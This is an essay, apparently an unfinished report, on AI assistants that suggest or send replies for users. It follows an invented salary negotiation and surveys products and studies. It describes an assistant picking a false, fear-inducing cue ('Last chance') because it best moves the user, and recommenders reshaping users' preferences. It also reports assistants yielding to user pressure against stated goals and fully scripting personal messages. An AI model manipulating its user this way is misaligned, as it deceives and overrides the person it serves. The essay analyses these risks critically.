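# AI assistants that shape a user's replies to reach the user's goals: manipulation and user control

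## How an assistant shapes what its user says

Some AI assistants act for one person, the user, and help them talk to other people by suggesting a line, writing a message or sending one. They use some information about the user's goal, such as a refund, a second date or a signed contract. The reply is whatever the user says or sends, whoever composed it, and the recipient is the person at the other end. A suggestion is what the assistant shows or speaks to the user, who may use it, change it or ignore it. The provider is the company that builds or runs the assistant.

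By late 2026 the largest AI companies were selling such assistants. In September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent (software that carries out tasks by itself). Muse takes on a goal that a user shares, plans how to reach it and can "negotiate on their behalf", according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The same month OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that read the apps a user has connected and "can work towards your goals 24/7", according to the launch text quoted in Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026). Smaller companies sell software and glasses that show people what to say during a conversation, and researchers have built an earpiece that whispers it.

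All of these are meant to affect the recipient, but they also affect the user, which is easier to miss.

### A raise, with an assistant in the ear

In an invented case, Ruth schedules deliveries for a freight company and earns $52,000 a year. She has told her assistant that she wants $58,000. It has her mail, her last two performance reviews and her notes on earlier meetings with her manager, Colin. The notes show that as soon as Colin goes quiet, Ruth softens whatever she had planned to say. On Thursday she sits down in his office with an earbud in, and she has not told him what it is for. Colin says that budgets are tight this year, then stops talking. The assistant has perhaps a second to suggest two or three words before Ruth has to respond.

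### The loop

The assistant first has to work out what is being said and who is saying it. The hardware for this is now common. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve representative smart glasses released between September 2023 and June 2026, all with at least three microphones. Software turns the speech into text as it arrives and labels the speakers. *LLAMAPIE* (Chen, Batchelder and colleagues, 2025) describes an in-ear prototype that does this in slices of about one second. The prototype also has a short written memory, with some biography of the wearer and two recent events relevant to the conversation. Ruth's assistant would have the salary target and the reviews in that memory.

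The assistant then predicts whether Colin will bargain, refuse or promise to look into it if Ruth names a figure. A language model can simulate his response. *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (2023) describes a system in which a model lists the people who can decide whether the communicator succeeds, writes a profile of each, and simulates how each would react to every candidate message. Language models often give near-identical ratings to messages of similar quality, so the simulated audiences compare the candidates two at a time. The system then uses a weighted sum across the audiences to choose the best message.

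The assistant also needs a user model, a prediction of how a particular user will react to a given suggestion, because a cue is useless if Ruth freezes on hearing it. *TRACER* (2026) trains something close to one. Its simulator takes information about a user and the conversation so far, and produces a rationale, a score for the user's intent and the user's next message. The simulated conversations run until the user drops out, until a turn limit, or until "conversion", the sales term for a customer doing what the seller hoped for. Predicting what Ruth will do is harder because she hears from the assistant and then speaks to somebody else, while these simulated users talk to the assistant itself.

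After making its predictions, the assistant picks a suggestion or stays silent. In the prototype that Chen and colleagues built, a small model listens all the time and decides when a cue would help. A larger model starts up only when the small one calls for a cue, and it either writes one to three words or cancels the cue. On recordings of real interviews, the prototype's response frequency was 5.8%, so it was mostly silent. Neither model predicts what a manager will think or what the wearer will do. The researchers trained both models on conversations and cues written by another language model. The prototype therefore imitates plausible help without aiming at any outcome.

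After hearing the cue, Ruth may repeat it, build a sentence around it or be too nervous to use it. In a study by Chen and colleagues, fifteen participants read a passage and then answered questions about it in an interview setting. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 87% when they wore the assistant, so people can use a word whispered to them mid-conversation. But those words were quiz answers, which the participants had every reason to repeat. A user may be less willing to repeat a cue about how much money to demand from their manager.

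Finally, the assistant can learn from the outcome. If Colin offers $55,000, the assistant has one more observation about him and one more about Ruth. Meta says Muse learns from conversations and gets "sharper along the way". Even Realities, a maker of smart glasses, offers a mode that reports afterward whether a conversation achieved its main purpose. The company presents the report as something for the wearer to read and does not mention using it to choose later cues. An assistant that did use it that way would learn, over a year of meetings, which cues work on Ruth.

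### The choice rule

The picking step fits on one line:

ŝ = arg maxₛ Σᵣ P(r | s, u) · E[G(r)]

For each suggestion it could make, the assistant goes through the replies the user might then give, multiplies the probability of each reply by how well that reply is expected to serve the goal, and adds up the results. It makes the suggestion with the highest total.

- s is a candidate suggestion, silence included. "arg max" means "the s for which the rest of the line is largest", and ŝ is that winning suggestion.
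- r is a reply that the user might give. The sign Σ adds up over all of them, including replies that ignore the suggestion.
- u stands for the user, or rather for what the assistant has on record about the user.
- P(r | s, u) is the probability that this user gives reply r after suggestion s. This is the user model.
- G(r) is the goal score, a number for how far things have moved toward the goal once the recipient has reacted to r. The recipient's reaction is uncertain, so the rule uses E[G(r)], the average over the possible reactions, weighted by how likely each one is. The prediction about the recipient enters here.

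Suppose the goal score in Ruth's case is extra pay in thousands of dollars a year, with all numbers invented. Given what Colin is like, firmly asking for $58,000 scores 4 on average, wondering aloud whether there is any room on pay scores 1.5, and dropping the subject scores 0. The assistant is weighing three cues.

| Cue in Ruth's ear | Chance of firm request | Chance of soft request | Chance she drops it | Total |
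|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Say fifty-eight" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.95 |
| "Leeds contract" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.60 |
| "Last chance" | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.10 |

The best reply is the same in every row. "Say fifty-eight" is the most direct way to ask for it, but it ranks last because Ruth hedges when somebody tells her what to say. "Leeds contract" reminds her of a deal she rescued in the spring, and she sits up a little. "Last chance" ranks first because it frightens her into speaking plainly.

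Colin hasn't mentioned a deadline, and there may not be one. This doesn't affect the total, because the rule scores a cue only by the replies it produces. A provider could penalize false cues or exclude them beforehand, but the rule alone does neither. With different numbers, the reminder would have scored highest and the assistant would have looked like a good coach.

This is an idealisation. A product may well run on just a language model instructed to be helpful. The most similar published method to the rule is the training reward in *CollabLLM* (2025), which scores a response by simulating how the conversation might continue and judging those continuations against an overall goal. There is some evidence that training with simulated users helps. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained with a realistic simulated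 user outperformed one trained on fixed conversations, whichever simulator was used for testing. Because the test users were also simulated, the result is weaker evidence about real users.

### Working on the recipient, working on the user

The rule multiplies two quantities, and a developer can set out to improve either.

An assistant can shape a reply for its effect on the recipient. In *Large Content And Behavior Models To Understand, Simulate, And Optimize Content*, Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on messages and records of how their receivers responded, including shares, likes, clicks and purchases. They were addressing what Shannon and Weaver's theory of communication calls the effectiveness level, which concerns whether a message produces the behaviour its sender wanted. The audience-simulating system from 2023 also focuses on the recipient. It looks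 for the message that works best on the audience and assumes that the communicator will send it.

The assistant also predicts how a suggestion will affect the user. In the table, the assistant's entire advantage, the difference between 1.95 and 3.10, comes from predicting Ruth, since Colin is the same in all three rows. *MIMESIS* (2026) shows how far this kind of training can go. An agent talks repeatedly with a simulated user, and the simulator generates the user's private thoughts and reactions along with the words. Those thoughts are used to write coaching notes on the agent's individual responses. Outside training the agent sees only the public conversation, but it has practiced with feedback on what simulated people were thinking and did not say. The agent is rewarded for completing tasks, and the aim is better help, but the same method would work with any other goal score.

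None of these systems combines the two halves as the rule does. Combining them seems to require engineering more than new discoveries. The obvious obstacle is time, since simulating dozens of possible replies and reactions could take much longer than the second that Ruth's assistant has. A provider can avoid this delay by running the simulations during training, as *CollabLLM* does.

### Checked drafts, live prompts and replies sent without asking

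How much the user model matters depends on what happens between the suggestion and the reply, which varies considerably across current products.

Some assistants write a whole message and wait for the user to check it. By early October 2026 OpenAI had given its ChatGPT app for Macs a plugin that can read and search a person's text messages and draft and send replies. By default, the user must explicitly approve each outgoing message, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to*. Muse also checks with the user before it sends an email. In OpenAI's own example for dots, which Reynar repeats, an early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and his dot prepared the invoice and sent it once he had approved it. Users who check a draft can read every word before the recipient does, and can take as long as they like. The assistant has to predict whether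 the user will send the draft and what they will change first.

Some assistants suggest what to say during a live conversation, while the other person waits for a reply. The Conversate feature of Even Realities' G2 glasses follows a conversation and displays suggested answers, background on people and recommended actions where only the wearer can see them. Its Pro Mode also draws on stored information about the wearer and their role in the conversation, which could at least serve as the basis for a user model. Cluely's *#1 AI assistant for meetings* advertises the question "What should I say?" with a finished answer below it, in which the salesperson recaps the order, promises a quote within the hour and proposes a kickoff call. Research prototypes include the whispering earpiece and *ChatMuse* (2026), a proactive mixed-reality agent for small groups talking in person.

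In Tom's Guide's *I zoned out and stopped listening to my fiancée*, a reviewer describes an ordinary use of smart glasses. The reviewer drifted off during the fiancée's story, read the transcript on the lenses when she stopped and expected a reaction, and asked a follow-up question without her noticing anything. It is unclear how many people use glasses this way, but the devices are spreading. According to market figures cited in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026), shipments of smart glasses without displays roughly tripled from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025. Such glasses can still speak into the wearer's ear.

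An assistant can also send replies without asking. The ChatGPT plugin does this if the user chooses "Always allow sending to this chat" instead of "Allow once", and OpenAI warns that this removes the final review (iClarified, 2026). Muse asks the user about sensitive actions but goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). So a single product can work in more than one mode, and the same person may check every message to an employer but none to a brother.

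When the assistant sends messages itself, the choice rule is simpler. The reply is whatever the assistant wrote, so P(r | s, u) is 1 for that message and only the recipient's reaction is left to predict. If Ruth had let her assistant handle her raise by email with Colin, it would have had no use for "Last chance" and would simply have asked for $58,000. Ruth's influence would then come from setting the goal and granting permission beforehand. She would also find out about mistakes late. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes mistakes in which users received chats seemingly meant for other people.

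An assistant's model of its user matters most when the assistant prompts the user during a live conversation. The user still composes the reply, so the assistant can influence the recipient only through how the user responds to a few words with little time to think.

### An early statement of the worry

Judith Donath predicted much of this in *Such good friends?* (2023), a short essay she wrote in November 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT. She wrote it for the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, which had asked how AI would have changed people's lives by 2040. Donath describes an assistant that speaks in the user's ear in a pleasant voice, supplying the names of half-forgotten acquaintances, an apt remark when conversation lags, and better words for hard conversations such as salary negotiations.

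Donath argues that such a voice would be so useful that people would get used to "waiting a beat before speaking" to catch the cue. They could turn the assistant off for fifteen minutes or until morning, but few would want to, and talking without it would come to feel like "a social nakedness". The provider would learn from every exchange which phrases, tones and timings persuade best. Most people would choose a free or cheap assistant subsidized by sponsors, and would end up speaking for those sponsors, often without knowing it. Donath also imagines an employer supplying an assistant that quietly encourages staff to work long hours and reject unions. If the freight company supplied Ruth's earbud, the cue after "budgets are tight" might be "Next year, then".

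Donath wrote that machines could not yet understand live conversation but would within a few years at most. Three years later, Conversate does a version of this. It also has an off switch, a double tap on the glasses that ends the session. Donath predicts that hardly anyone will use such a switch, but the essay offers no data for this. Meta states that Muse does not share a person's conversations with Meta's advertising systems. If that is true, it closes one of the routes to sponsor influence that Donath feared, but it would not show what Meta trains the assistant to achieve.

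Most of the essay is about assistants that serve somebody other than the user. Donath also worries briefly that even an assistant that acts in its user's interest endangers free will and autonomy, because it has the power to persuade. She does not develop this point, though it is the harder problem. For sponsored assistants, she mentions one remedy, a certified independent assistant for those who can pay. That would not help Ruth, whose assistant already has no sponsor and picked "Last chance" while pursuing only the goal she gave it.

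## Which of the user's goals the assistant serves

The choice rule scored Ruth's replies by extra pay because she told the assistant to pursue it. She also wants other things, some of which conflict with getting extra pay. With a different goal score, the same assistant would suggest a different reply, even if its predictions about Ruth and Colin stayed the same.

A stated goal is what the user has told the assistant to pursue, in Ruth's case $58,000. A momentary preference is what the user wants right now. When Colin goes quiet, Ruth wants the silence to end without anybody getting annoyed. The aspirational self is the person the user wants to become. For example, Ruth might have told the assistant in January that she wanted to become someone who stands up for herself without needing a push.

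| Goal | What counts as success | Reply that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | $58,000, or as close as she can get | "I'm asking for fifty-eight thousand." |
| Momentary preference | The silence ends and nobody is upset | "No, I understand. Maybe next year." |
| Aspirational self | Ruth speaks up without a push | "I find this hard to ask, but I think you underpay me." |

To get the last of these replies, the assistant probably has to keep quiet and let Ruth choose her own words, and she may earn less as a result.

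Ruth's stated goal is the obvious one to serve because she chose it calmly and in advance, but she chose it before she knew that budgets were tight, and a salary figure leaves out what she would give up to get it. The phrase "last chance" serves the stated goal very well, but it works by frightening her, which is the sort of push she hoped to outgrow.

Ruth's momentary preference may be partly weakness, but it also reflects things she can see in the room that she couldn't see when she set the target. If Colin looks about to lose his own job, backing off may be sensible. Her aspirational self seems the deepest of the three and might settle conflicts between the other two.

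### The Anchoring Problem

In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, the Oxford philosopher Lang (2025) describes an AI adviser that would aim at the user's aspirational self, the person the user wants to be. It would use interviews, questionnaires and perhaps the user's digital records to build one model of the user today and another of the aspirational self. It would then answer each question with whatever it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap between the two. Lang has in mind advice about the user's own decisions, but an assistant that suggests replies would need the same target.

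A person's aspirational self is hard to define. Their picture of it may leave important questions open. Someone who stands up for herself might hold out for $58,000, accept $55,000 cheerfully or resign. The picture may be incoherent, as it would be if Ruth also wanted to be a colleague whom nobody ever finds difficult. It changes over time too, and in two years Ruth may no longer admire people who push.

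Lang calls the resulting difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user started with, but this may hold users to a life they have outgrown. It can instead "chase the horizon" and readjust to the user's current values and aspirations, but then it may treat every excuse as a change in values.

In Lang's example, a user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser's records describe a lapsed vegetarian who wants to give up meat again, so it appeals to that aspiration. The user replies that this isn't who they are. The adviser may have misunderstood the user from the beginning, or the user may have changed. Or the user may be giving in to temptation against their own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia, and disowning the aspiration to excuse it.

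Lang suggests distinguishing "I never wanted that", which points to a bad model of the user's goals, from "I no longer want that", which points to a real change in them. This works if the user is honest and knows what they want, but a user who is making excuses can say either.

Lang wants the adviser to side by default with the values that the user endorses on reflection, but to leave them open to challenge because they can be wrong. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wicked, and an adviser loyal to Huck's considered values would have told him to turn Jim in. Lang wants the adviser and the user to reason together to tell growth from excuse-making, but Ruth has only about a second to do that.

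Lang also points out in a footnote that an aspiration includes wishes about how to achieve it. Someone may want to lose 20 pounds by Christmas through diet and exercise, but not want to lose them in a month by any means necessary. Likewise, Ruth may want to become bolder without wanting her assistant to scare her into it, and an assistant that records only her goal will miss this.

Lang also wants to protect users from "value hijacking". He never defines the phrase, but he comes closest when he describes the interference problem, in which an adviser that tries to describe a user's values and project them forward may end up supplying them. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, so a user may accept a false claim about themselves and then act on it until it comes true. If the assistant kept telling Ruth that she is ambitious at heart, she might start applying for jobs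 she had never wanted, even if nobody at the provider intended this.

Lang expects the risk to be highest for people who consult the adviser constantly, who are isolated or impressionable, or whose adviser plays on their biases and emotions. He answers that an adviser with no influence would be useless, and that advertisers, political campaigns and friends already influence people, often with less consent. He would make cautious forms of influence the default.

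That fairly answers the complaint that advisers influence people at all. It does less to address hijacking, because Lang's adviser relies heavily on the user's testimony to correct its mistakes, and a user who has come to believe a false description will confirm it.

### When the user argues against their own goal

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tests how firmly existing models keep to a user's goal when the user pushes against it. Kelley and Riedl used a language model to write 250 scenarios in which a person has a long-term goal and a preference that conflicts with it. In one, the person wants to stick to a budget but also wants reasons to buy something.

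One copy of the language model Qwen3 235B played the assistant, with instructions to help the user reach the goal. Another copy played the user and argued for the preference over ten rounds. After each round, a different model judged whether the assistant had given in.

Kelley and Riedl ran three versions. In the generic version, the assistant had no profile of the user. In the personalised version, it had a short invented profile with details such as age, education and personality. In the third version, the simulated user also argued from personal experience, bringing in feelings, family and friends.

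The odds that the assistant would give way rose by roughly 40% with each round (log-odds coefficient 0.35). Adding the profile made no detectable difference (−0.04, p = 0.85). Personal arguments raised the odds to about 4.6 times those in the generic version (1.53, p < 0.001). We can't tell from these ratios how often the assistant gave way.

Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation gives a model the reasons to put immediate gratification first. Their results support a narrower claim, because information about the user had no measurable effect by itself, while there was a large effect when the user pleaded a personal case. The profiles also contained little information, only randomly drawn traits, whereas Ruth's assistant has her mail and notes.

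The set-up probably made giving way more likely. The assistant's instructions listed reasons to please the user, such as better satisfaction and retention, and told it to consider immediate concerns as well as long-term goals. The simulated user was told to resist any advice that required effort. The scoring also assumes one answer to the Anchoring Problem. Each scenario stipulates that the person genuinely wants the goal, so any move toward the preference counts as a failure. The test can therefore detect an assistant that follows the user's immediate preference away from the goal, but not one that refuses to believe a user whose goal has really changed.

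The rest of the study measures epistemic independence in nine models, meaning how far they keep to their own judgment instead of adopting the user's. A judge model compared pairs of responses, one written with a user profile and one without, so 50% would mean that the profile made no difference. On personal-advice questions, the response written with a profile was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of pairs, but it accepted the user's framing of the problem more readily in only 26.8%. With a profile, the models were warmer and also more willing to challenge the user. In debates, the response written with a profile was more open to the user's position in 70.4% of pairs, although the judge measured openness largely by hedging and questions.

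Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role. They say a profile makes a model more independent as an adviser and more accommodating as a peer. This is plausible, but they count the goal scenarios as peer conversations even though the model's job in them is to help a client. The advice questions also differ because nobody argues back in them, so pushback may explain the results as well as role does.

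### When the help changes the goal

Lang's adviser tries to find out what the user wants, but help can also change what the user wants. Suppose "Last chance" works and Ruth gets her raise. After a year of similar cues, she is glad to be pushed, though she would have hated the idea before they began. Should the assistant count this as a success?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the question mathematically. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It has states of the world, actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it vary with the person:

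T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)  and  R_θ(s, a, s′)

- s is the state of the world, a is the AI's action, and s′ is the state that follows.
- θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. θ′ is their cognitive state after the action.
- T is the probability of ending up in s′ and θ′. An action can therefore change the person as well as the world.
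- R_θ is the score that the person gives the step when in cognitive state θ. The same person may score the same step differently in another state.

In this model, the AI influences a person if the person's cognitive states develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of acting is best according to every version of the person that could come about.

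In one case, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. How she scores these two options depends on whether she is tired or energised when asked.

| | Trainer does nothing | Trainer nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | +10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the trainer adds up the scores Diana gives at each step. Over two steps, nudging earns −100 and then +100, for a total of 0, while leaving her alone earns 20. Over three steps, nudging earns 100 and leaving her alone earns 30. A trainer that plans three steps ahead will override her objection, and she will be glad afterward. Many people would approve, though Diana may have had every right to spend the evening on the couch.

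Carroll and colleagues then apply the same scores to a different example. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a recommender system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The same calculation now favors turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. A system whose choices depend only on the scores must nudge both Diana and Bob, or neither.

They compare eight rules for whose judgment should count.

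| Who judges success | What Diana's trainer does | Failure or cost |
|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | Nudges | Rewards making the user easier to please |
| The user at the end | Nudges | Excuses any influence that the user later approves of |
| The user at the start | Leaves her alone | Can lock in old views, or make the later user miserable |
| The user as they would have developed without the AI | Leaves her alone | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still influence them badly |
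| The user at each moment, with all influence on their development forbidden | Leaves her alone | Often permits nothing useful |
| The user now, looking one step ahead | Leaves her alone | Misses delayed harm and makes the AI less capable |
| One version chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still push the user away from that version |
| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as with no AI | Leaves her alone | Often permits only inaction |

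An assistant judged by what the user wanted at the start can still change the user profoundly, even though it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him to write. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the original Derek would have approved.

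Judging by the user at each moment might justify converting Bob if his later enjoyment outweighs his earlier distaste, but Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes the two Bobs score on a common scale. If the early Bob knew that the system would add up the scores, he could report a much larger loss to protect himself. The later Bob could answer with a larger gain, and the model sets no limit on this escalation.

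Making a recommender look only one step ahead doesn't remove the problem either. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a recommender that ignores later effects will choose it when one that plans further ahead wouldn't.

The most careful of the eight rules is that every version of the user must do at least as well. In Ruth's meeting, this rule would keep her safe from her assistant, but she would probably get no raise. "Last chance" fails the rule if any version of her would be worse off for the scare. "Leeds contract" is only a true reminder, and Ruth may be grateful for it next year. But the version of her who just wants the silence to end would rather not hear that either, so the assistant has to stay silent.

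These toy cases assume that the AI already knows every version of the person and how each would score each step, whereas real assistants have to guess. The assumption strengthens the argument, since the conflict remains even with perfect knowledge. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge an important gap, which is that a person in their model can't directly express a preference about being influenced. Diana might say on Sunday, "Nudge me on weekdays, even if I complain," but Bob has said nothing like that. That looks like the difference between the two cases, and it resembles Lang's point about how a person wants to reach an aspiration.

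Even a standing instruction can go out of date. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant then has two clear but conflicting instructions and still has to decide which to follow.

### What goal support achieves

People often ask for help because they want a push to overcome a momentary preference. There is some evidence that such help works, though the effects are modest and at least one faded.

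HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks at suitable moments. Its first trial ran for 42 days with 37 adults, according to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalyses the data. Up to five times a day, at times users had picked, the app randomly sent a suggestion or sent nothing, so researchers could compare the half hours that followed in each case.

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* reports that a walking suggestion added an average of 59 steps, or 24%, to the next half hour. At the start of the trial it added 271 steps, more than doubling the count, but the effect shrank over time. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect. These prompts served the users' plan to be more active rather than their wish to stay put, and users could ignore them.

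Results from similar apps are mixed. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a systematic review, counts four repeated-randomisation trials in which prompts raised activity soon afterward and three in which they made no difference. It also pools four conventional randomised trials and finds a gain of 534 steps a day (95% confidence interval −79 to 1,147), so the true effect could be zero.

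The HeartSteps II protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, extended the design to a year, which is long enough to show whether prompts keep working. One study of the data, *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior*, models only ten participants. The researchers chose them partly because their records had few gaps, so the study can't show whether the prompts kept working for everyone else.

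Conversation can help earlier, when people are choosing their goals. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults to three groups and asked each person to set three career goals for the coming month. One group talked for about 22 minutes with Leon, a career coach running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Another answered written questions on similar topics, and the third got no support.

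Two weeks later, the 323 participants remaining in the analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. Leon's advantage over no support was 0.33 standard deviations (p = 0.016), a small to moderate effect. Its advantage over the questionnaire was 0.08 standard deviations and not statistically significant, so a good list of questions may provide most of the benefit.

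Leon made people feel more accountable for their goals than the questionnaire did, by 0.43 standard deviations, and those who felt more accountable reported more progress. The trial had only one follow-up, at two weeks, so it can't show whether the progress lasted. Across all three groups, average felt accountability fell from 3.51 to 3.13 on a seven-point scale between the two sessions.

Leon also changed what people aimed for. Although the task was to set career goals, 40.3% of the goals in Leon's group had nothing to do with careers, compared with 13.2% among people with no support and 10.6% in the questionnaire group. Schimpf and colleagues think the conversation may have uncovered priorities that mattered more to people. That explanation fits Leon's instructions, which were to follow the user's priorities and not impose goals. But people in Leon's group did not, on average, rate their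 goals as any more their own than people in the other groups did. Within Leon's group, people who set at least one non-career goal gave higher ratings than those who set only career goals, but the trial didn't assign people to these subgroups. The trial can't distinguish goals that Leon uncovered from goals that Leon introduced, and it measured success by progress toward whichever goals people had when the conversation ended.

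## Whose words the reply contains

Suppose "Leeds contract" works and Ruth tells Colin that she is asking for $58,000. She chose the figure and the wording, but the assistant chose the argument and when to make it. If Colin later learns about the earbud, he and Ruth may both wonder who was asking him for money. Colin takes what she says as evidence of what she wants and how strongly she feels, and she has to return to work on Friday having said it.

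### Composed, approved or endorsed

A reply might count as the user's own because the user composed it. A looser test requires only that the user approved it, meaning they saw the words, could have refused them and let them go out. A third test is whether the user would endorse the reply on reflection, after calming down and learning the relevant facts. The same questions arose long before AI about words written by secretaries and speechwriters.

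| Case | Did the user compose it? | Did the user approve it? | Would the user endorse it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated letter | Yes, apart from the typist's corrections | Yes, by signing it | Usually, unless the user was in a temper |
| Speechwriter's text | Mostly not | Yes, often after several drafts | Usually, if the speaker chose the position |
| Accepted autocomplete | In part | Yes, with one keystroke | Unclear, since few people look back |
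| Whispered line | Not if the user repeats it, partly if they build on it | Barely, in about a second | Known only afterward |

People don't always stand by replies they compose themselves. A man may dictate every word of a furious letter to his brother and say by evening that it wasn't like him. Ruth's unaided "No, I understand. Maybe next year" would be entirely her own work, but she would probably regret it before she reached her desk.

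People can also own words they didn't write. When a minister reads out a speechwriter's text, "my speechwriter wrote that" doesn't excuse a broken promise. The minister had days to read the draft, the authority to cut parts of it and enough knowledge to spot a false claim. Approving an autocomplete suggestion involves much less scrutiny. Accepting it takes one keystroke, while refusing it means thinking of something else to write. A user who hears a whispered suggestion may be halfway through saying it before they have judged it.

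Approval also means little if the user can't judge the content. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, point out that writing something coherent no longer requires even a little know-how. They ask whether people can take responsibility for output that goes beyond what they know, or feel that it is theirs. A salesperson who reads a fluent technical answer off a screen has approved it by not stopping it, but may have no idea whether it is right.

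Schiller and colleagues also discuss the standard that users should recognise the actions an assistant takes on their behalf as something they "would or could have done themselves". Ruth could have asked firmly for $58,000, but she could also have said almost anything else, so "could" rules out very little. If the standard is what she would have said, it rules out the firm request, because she wanted help saying things she doesn't say alone.

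Endorsement handles this case better, since Ruth can be glad she made a request that she would never have made unprompted. It also comes closest to what people mean when they call words their own. Approval is better for deciding who is accountable for a reply, and composition for deciding whose skill and style it shows. But endorsement is hard to establish, because people reflect on their replies later, if at all, and usually in private. Their answer can also depend on when they are asked, as Diana's did.

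### What people hand over to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for all this in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so this is partly a company's study of its own product.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. By values they mean lasting principles, not passing preferences. Action distortion concerns the mismatch between actions and values. In their example, a person who cares about a forest wants to oppose a plan to clear it and, short of time, asks an AI to draft a public comment. The person understands the facts and knows what matters to them, but the comment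 sent in their name doesn't say what they think. It passes the approval test described above but fails the endorsement test.

A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured action distortion *potential*, which is present when users largely delegate value-laden actions to the AI. This measure is closer to the composition test. A model rated each conversation on a four-level scale.

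| Action distortion potential | What the model looked for |
|---|---|
| None | The assistant helps clarify goals, or helps only with technical or low-stakes tasks |
| Mild | The user asks for direction on small decisions, such as whether to send a message now, but stays in charge |
| Moderate | The user regularly delegates significant individual decisions and keeps asking what to do |
| Severe | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different parts of life |

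Ruth's single meeting would probably count as mild. Having the assistant write every message in a long quarrel with a partner could count as moderate or worse, even if each message expressed exactly what the user meant.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for all three kinds of distortion and for four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it and personal vulnerability. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as regret. Models then summarised the behaviour they had seen, grouped similar summaries and described each group, so that the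 researchers could study patterns without exposing individual users.

More than 95% of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of the human rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with any human rating except "none". The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating on any measure.

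Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorted actions was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The 8% figure includes conversations in which Claude confirmed a user's theory about what a partner was secretly feeling or ruled on who was right in an argument, as well as those in which it wrote romantic messages for the user.

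Ghostwriting does show up when the researchers look at action distortion alone. They grouped 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential and coded the assistant's behaviour in each group. The most common behaviour was complete scripting, in which the assistant writes a ready-to-send message on a personal matter and the user appears to send it unchanged. The most common subject was personal relationships, followed by careers.

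One group of severe cases involves romantic messages. In conversations of 50 to 100 or more exchanges, Claude supplied exact wording, emojis, the number of hours to wait before sending, and estimates of the chances, which amounts to a rough version of the choice rule. Users asked what to say before nearly every message, sent the answer with few or no changes, and came back for the next one. In other groups, Claude wrote scripts for breakups, job interviews and confrontations with relatives. Users sometimes pushed back, more often than they did when Claude judged other people's characters, but they accepted the scripts much more often than they objected.

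People don't necessarily lose control by asking someone else for words, and Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to another's judgment can be harmless. The scripting results show how often people stop writing their own messages. Whether the messages were still theirs in a deeper sense depends on what the users later thought of them.

### Approval first, regret later

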